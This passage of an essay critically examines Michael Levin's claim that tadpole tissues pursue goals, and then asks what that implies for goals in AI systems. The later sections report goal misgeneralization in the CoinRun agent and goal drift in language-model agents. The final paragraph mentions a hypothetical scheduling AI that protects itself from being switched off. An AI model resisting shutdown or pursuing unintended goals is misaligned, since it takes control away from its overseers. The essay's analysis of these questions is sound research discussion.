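Nagel tried to exclude cases like a marble in a bowl by requiring a certain independence between the variables involved. Shivering warms a cold body, but a drug might stop the shivering while the body stays cold. The force on the marble, by contrast, follows directly from its position in the bowl. When Levin summarizes what he takes from this tradition, he mentions plasticity and persistence but not independence.

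Levin can answer the marble objection because his definition also requires a system to use energy to reach its goal and to have mechanisms that measure its state and store a setpoint. The tadpole's face must then meet the same requirements. Growing tissue uses energy whether or not it has a target, so its energy use isn't evidence of one, and nobody has found the mechanisms that would measure the face's state or store its setpoint.

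A thermostat has all the required parts, but many people would deny that it has goals or preferences. Levin replies that human goals must have evolved from something much simpler, and that a basic feedback circuit is a good candidate for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. He thinks it implausible that parents without true preferences ever produced offspring that suddenly had them.

Gradual evolution makes a sharp boundary unlikely, but the earliest precursor need not have had a small amount of the later ability. Wings, for example, evolved gradually from limbs that were no use for flight.

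Levin goes further, writing that a minimal goal-directedness "permeates all of physics". If so, calling the tadpole's tissues goal-directed doesn't distinguish them from the marble. He would probably accept this, because his framework is meant to determine how much agency a system has, and of what kind. But then the tadpole result needs to show that the tissues have more than the marble's kind of agency, and convergence alone doesn't show that.

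### Local rules and the lesson of Driesch

Tissues might also correct a face without storing any description of the whole. Local rules can include feedback, although Levin portrays most biologists as treating development like clockwork, in which cells follow local rules with no feedback from the result. Suppose that a nostril moves towards the midpoint between two neighbouring structures, at positions 0 and 20. If displaced, it will return to 10, although nothing stores the number 10. If an experimenter moves the second neighbour to 30, the nostril will settle at 15, whereas a nostril with its own stored position would go back to 10.

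Levin replies that every decision, including one made by a brain, looks like simple mechanism when examined closely enough. The larger system can shape the conditions in which its parts act, so that each part serves a larger goal while following a local rule. He relates this to the philosopher Daniel McShea's account of "upper-directed" systems, in which a larger structure directs the behaviour of the things within it.

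This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that finding local rules would disprove a larger goal, but it isn't evidence for one. If local rules explain the whole correction, we don't need to add a stored target face unless an experiment can change that target separately, as the planarian experiments seem to do for head number.

A similar inference has gone wrong before. In 1891 the German embryologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of sea urchin embryos and found that each could grow into a small but complete larva. He was right that the cells were not following a fixed program for making half a body. But he came to believe that no machine could do this, since half a machine does not become a whole one, and he proposed that a non-physical principle, which he called entelechy, guided development. Later biologists explained such recovery by interactions between cells.

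Levin uses the same kind of evidence as Driesch, including embryos that form twins when divided, but he is not a vitalist. He argues that cybernetics has made purposeful behaviour an ordinary engineering matter, and he looks for the tissues' target in physical signals that experimenters can change. Both he and Driesch infer a particular kind of cause from a robust result. Driesch underestimated what interacting cells could do, and someone who infers from the tadpoles' recovery that their tissues store a pattern of the face may be making the same mistake.

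### Does the tissue know what a face looks like?

The dispute is also about which words to use. Many scientists follow the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's principle that one should not explain behaviour by a higher mental ability when a lower one is enough. By this principle, one should say that the tadpole's face corrects errors without attributing intelligence or knowledge to it.

Levin thinks the principle doesn't make explanations usefully simpler. In his view, attributing too little cognition is also a mistake, and a serious one if it stops researchers from finding easier ways to control tissue. He recommends dropping the quotation marks around mental terms such as "knows", because he sees only differences of degree. Students who learn about the tadpoles ask how the tissue knows what a correct face is, and Levin calls this the right question.

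But the question assumes that something in the tissue knows. One could instead ask what makes the organs stop where they do. The answer could be a stored pattern, a signal from neighbouring organs or a balance of forces.

Levin has proposed an experiment that would support the cognitive vocabulary much better than the tadpoles do. He predicts that researchers could use rewards and punishments to train tissues to build particular structures, which neither a spring nor an ordinary thermostat could learn to do. In 2022 he said that his laboratory was working on this. He also says that researchers can investigate his biological hypotheses without accepting that minds are everywhere, so they could look for a stored target in the tadpole's face and call it just a setpoint.

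## What the tadpoles imply about goals in AI systems

By Levin's definition, a machine can have a goal just as living tissue can, but he seldom uses the tadpoles to make this point. The main link between the tadpoles and AI is a computer model in which numbers put themselves in order, and the model supports weaker conclusions than he draws from it.

### Levin on AI and alignment

In an interview with Thought Economics, Levin said that nobody has a good account of why proteins could support a mind and silicon couldn't. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, likewise treat goals as a matter of degree in any material. They compare agents by their "cognitive light cone", the extent in space and time of the largest goal an agent can pursue. A bacterium's cone covers the sugar around it, while a person may try to stabilise food prices for the next century.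 In their view, current AI systems can be flexible within a task, but people usually supply the training data, the possible actions and the rewards, so the systems have little autonomy, though this is changing rapidly.

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, Levin argues that "human flourishing" is too poorly defined to serve as a target, because societies disagree about what a good life is. Some denounce even free thinking and physical safety. He says this isn't moral relativism, and that developers will have to choose particular values and should say openly which ones. In an earlier interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Convergent Evolution*, he saw no hope of "a single alignment", since even the two halves of a split brain can disagree about whether God exists.

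This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an AI to bring about the good life. It matters less for narrower aims, such as building an AI that admits its mistakes or lets its operators switch it off, which people with very different values could all want. The argument also doesn't depend on biology.

Levin's second claim does come from his research. He thinks AI systems may have motivations that their designers didn't put there and don't know how to set. In a 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Michael Levin*), he said a language model's words may be a "red herring", because developers force it to produce language, and whatever it does of its own accord may be something nobody has looked for. He doesn't claim to know this, and he allows that the language and this other behavior may turn out to be linked.

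The misplaced faces play almost no part in these arguments. Neither the alignment essay nor the interview with Thought Economics mentions them. Pezzulo and Levin instead use a tadpole with eyes grafted onto its tail, which can still learn from what those eyes detect. It uses the misplaced eyes without moving them. Levin mentions a scrambled frog face on the Lex Fridman Podcast, but only to explain what the sorting model represents.

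### Numbers that sort themselves

*Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) treats the head-to-tail arrangement of organs as a list of numbers to be sorted. It cites the tadpoles as an example of this process but, like TAME, wrongly dates the correction to metamorphosis.

In this model, each of 100 numbers is a "cell" that runs its own copy of a simple rule, whereas an ordinary sorting program works through the whole list from outside. Under the bubble-sort rule, a cell swaps with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. Under the insertion rule, it moves left past a larger neighbour once the cells to its left are in order. Under the selection rule, each cell has a target position, initially the leftmost. It takes that position unless a smaller number is already there, in which case its target shifts to the next position along. All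 three rules sorted the list without central control.

The researchers then added faulty cells. Some could not start a swap but could take part in one, and others could not move at all. The researchers counted an error for each cell smaller than the cell to its left. Self-sorting lists ended with fewer errors than lists sorted by ordinary programs. Bubble sort averaged no errors with one faulty but movable cell and 1.91 with one immovable cell.

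Under the bubble-sort rule, cells swap only with their neighbours, so no number can get past an immovable cell. Levin's claim on the podcast that the list still gets sorted, with the other numbers moving around the broken one, therefore can't be true of such a cell. The numbers on each side sort separately, which produces at most two errors by the researchers' count, but if the immovable cell is in the middle of the list, about half of the other numbers will be on the wrong side.

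Of the results, Levin most emphasises "delayed gratification", the ability to move away from a goal to reach it later. This ability distinguishes Romeo from the iron filings in James's example. Zhang and colleagues tracked "sortedness", the share of cells larger than the cell to their left. If sortedness fell by *y* and then rose by *x*, they scored the episode as (*x* − *y*)/*y*. The average score rose with the number of faulty cells under two of the rules, but showed no clear trend under selection sort.

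| Rule | No faulty cells | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Insertion sort | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.19 |

The researchers conclude that the numbers backtrack more when there are obstacles, although no rule specifies this. But the score compares the size of each recovery with the size of the drop before it, so it can rise without more backtracking.

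There is also a more basic problem, which the paper doesn't discuss: bubble sort can get a positive delayed-gratification score even with no faulty cells. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, two numbers are larger than the one to their left. Bubble sort swaps the 4 and the 1, giving 2, 1, 4, 3, where only one number is. Two more swaps give 1, 2, 3, 4, where three are. Sortedness has fallen by one step and then risen by two, which gives a score of 1.

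Another way to measure distance from the goal is to count all the pairs in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. The same four lists have 3, 2, 1 and 0 such pairs. Swapping two neighbours that are out of order always lowers this count by exactly one, so by this measure bubble sort and insertion sort never move away from the goal, with or without faulty cells. Similarly, a marble rolling down a winding chute sometimes gets further from the exit in a straight line but never goes uphill. A tadpole's eye that seemed to take a detour might also never move away from its goal under a different measure of distance.

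Levin bases his conclusions about hidden motivations on another result. When the researchers randomly assigned different sorting rules to cells, those with the same rule tended to cluster partway through the sorting, although no cell could detect another's rule. In a mixture of bubble and selection sort, the share of neighbours with matching rules rose from 0.5 to 0.72. In a control where the two supposedly different rules were identical, it reached 0.65. On the podcast, Levin calls this clustering an intrinsic motivation and says it is what the system "wants to do".

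The paper offers a simpler explanation for the clusters. Selection sort needs fewer than half as many swaps as the other two rules, so its cells may reach their places first and end up side by side. The researchers tested this by allowing repeated numbers, so that clusters could survive in a sorted list. Clusters lasted to the end in the two mixtures of a fast rule and a slow one, but peaked early in the mixture of bubble and insertion sort, which are about equally fast. The researchers accept that speed can explain this pattern. By Levin's own definition, clustering would count as a goal only if the clusters also re-formed after someone broke them up, and the paper reports no such test.

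As a model of the tadpole, the study supports local rules more than a stored plan of the face. Each cell holds only its own number, which it compares with those of other cells, and no cell stores the finished list.

### Goal-like behaviour without explicit goals

An older computer model looks more like a healing tadpole. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Alexander Mordvintsev, Ettore Randazzo and colleagues, including Levin, trained a grid of simulated cells to grow from a single cell into a picture, such as a lizard. Every cell used the same small neural network and could sense only its immediate neighbours. The researchers repeatedly compared the result with the intended picture and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. When they erased part of the lizard, the cells regrew it, but reliably only if the training had included damage.

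The trained cells share a rule that tends to produce the lizard, so they correct errors without comparing the result to a stored copy. This weakens Levin's inference from error correction to comparison with a stored target. His group still works on such systems, and The Levin Lab lists a 2026 preprint on using them for morphogenesis and motor control.

*Limbomorphs* (Alvarez and Levin, 2026) describes software that generates three-second looping animations from a mathematical function and lets users breed the ones they like. Some animations happen to look like swimming creatures. When the researchers drew walls on the screen, one of these animations, the "Fish", avoided them, and another, the "Jellyfish", arranged itself around a small maze.

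The function takes a point's coordinates, its distance from the centre and the time, and returns a colour. Drawing a wall changes how the software measures distance, which bends the picture. The formula computes each frame independently of the one before, so the creature lacks even a simple feedback loop for sensing a wall and responding to it. Alvarez and Levin leave open whether this is goal-directed behaviour or only looks like it. They compare the Fish to a creature in Lenia, another simulated world. That creature avoids regions where it can sense nothing, but Lenia has local rules that carry its creatures from one moment to the next.

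Levin reads these cases as evidence that minimal goals are widespread and that people are bad at noticing them. He doesn't think everything qualifies, though. He and Pezzulo suggest that a simple loop running through a list of numbers may not be flexible enough. The cases could instead mean that the behavioural test is too easy to pass. The Limbomorphs support this second reading, because something with no feedback can look as if it is avoiding obstacles. To tell whether a system is pursuing a goal or only appears to be, researchers have to examine its mechanism as well as its behaviour.

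### Moving the coin

Behavioural tests can also mislead when a system clearly does pursue something. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent became good at getting it. When the researchers then put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

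Nobody seems to have compared this experiment with the tadpoles, but the comparison is useful. If the researchers had left the coin where it was and changed only the agent's starting point, the agent would have reached the coin from many places and despite many obstacles. They would have concluded from this plasticity and persistence that it was seeking the coin. Changing the start shows how robustly a system reaches an end, but to identify that end, researchers have to separate things that normally go together, such as the coin and its usual location.

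The 2012 experiment changed the organs' starting positions. The equivalent of moving the coin would be shifting a structure beside a healthy organ to see whether the organ follows it, as in the neighbour test described earlier.

Researchers have begun to measure goal-directedness in language models too. Tom Everitt and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), defined it as how far a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. They tested models on the separate parts of a task, then checked whether the models did as well on the whole task as those abilities predicted. This distinguishes a model that can't do something from one that can but doesn't. Most models did worse than predicted, and encouraging prompts helped only moderately.

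Rauno Arike and colleagues measured persistence in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) by giving agents a goal and then exposing them to competing ones. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting, but every model tested drifted to some degree. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies.

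These tests start from a stated goal, so they can't reveal the kind that worries Levin, a goal nobody thought to look for. Pezzulo and Levin propose a broader programme for 2026 and after. Researchers would disturb AI systems as biologists disturb organisms, analyse how the systems fail, and ask whether they generate their own goals or take them from others. For a language model, the equivalent of moving the coin would be to find an instruction that usually coincides with what earns reward, then create a case where the two conflict.

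### How far the comparison goes

Few writers on AI alignment appear to cite Levin, and the Picasso tadpoles hardly feature in their work. Online discussions mention him mainly in connection with how to define an agent's boundaries. Levin himself discussed what morphogenesis implies for AI in *Biological and Technological Information Processing*, a talk at the AGI-25 conference in Iceland. The inferences below are therefore mostly his, or ones a reader might naturally draw.

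One implication is that simple parts can reliably reach a goal that none of them represents. The simulated regrowing lizard shows this more clearly than the tadpole, because its designers know every rule its cells follow.

Another implication is that an AI system may have a goal even if it only follows its programming, just as a tissue may have one even if its cells follow local rules. We still need evidence like CoinRun's to tell whether a particular program has a goal and what it is.

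Robustness is also no evidence that a goal is good. The CoinRun agent was very capable even as it ran past the coin. In biology, Pezzulo and Levin describe cancer as cells that stop serving the body's goals and competently pursue their own. Levin takes some comfort from anthrobots, small moving clusters that his laboratory grows from adult human airway cells. In the first test of their behavior, they healed a scratch in a layer of neurons. But on the podcast he calls this a single observation and says the next twenty might be harmful.

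The analogy between a tadpole's face and an AI system is weak in several respects. Natural selection has presumably favoured frogs whose faces work, so we should expect their tissues to tend towards a working face. Levin objects that selection can't fully explain such behaviour, since anthrobots were never selected for what they do, although evolution did shape their cells. Training also selects, but it rewards behaviour in particular situations, and in CoinRun that didn't determine which of two goals the agent would pursue. A developer can't assume that a trained system will return to the intended goal as a tadpole's jaw returns to its normal shape, and even tadpoles fail to correct some defects.

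The face's target, if it has one, is also very narrow. It concerns the arrangement of a few organs, across millimetres and over weeks. An AI agent, by contrast, can act on other people's computers and follow instructions about almost anything.

Much of the concern about AI goals is about planning. Freestone, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an AI that manages someone's schedule and, if it is competent enough, may realise that it can't do this if someone switches it off, and so take steps to protect itself. Nothing like this happened in the tadpole experiments, even when pergolide stopped misplaced nostrils from recovering. A system can correct errors without modelling the future or anticipating what might interfere. The tadpoles are therefore not evidence for or against self-preservation in AI systems.
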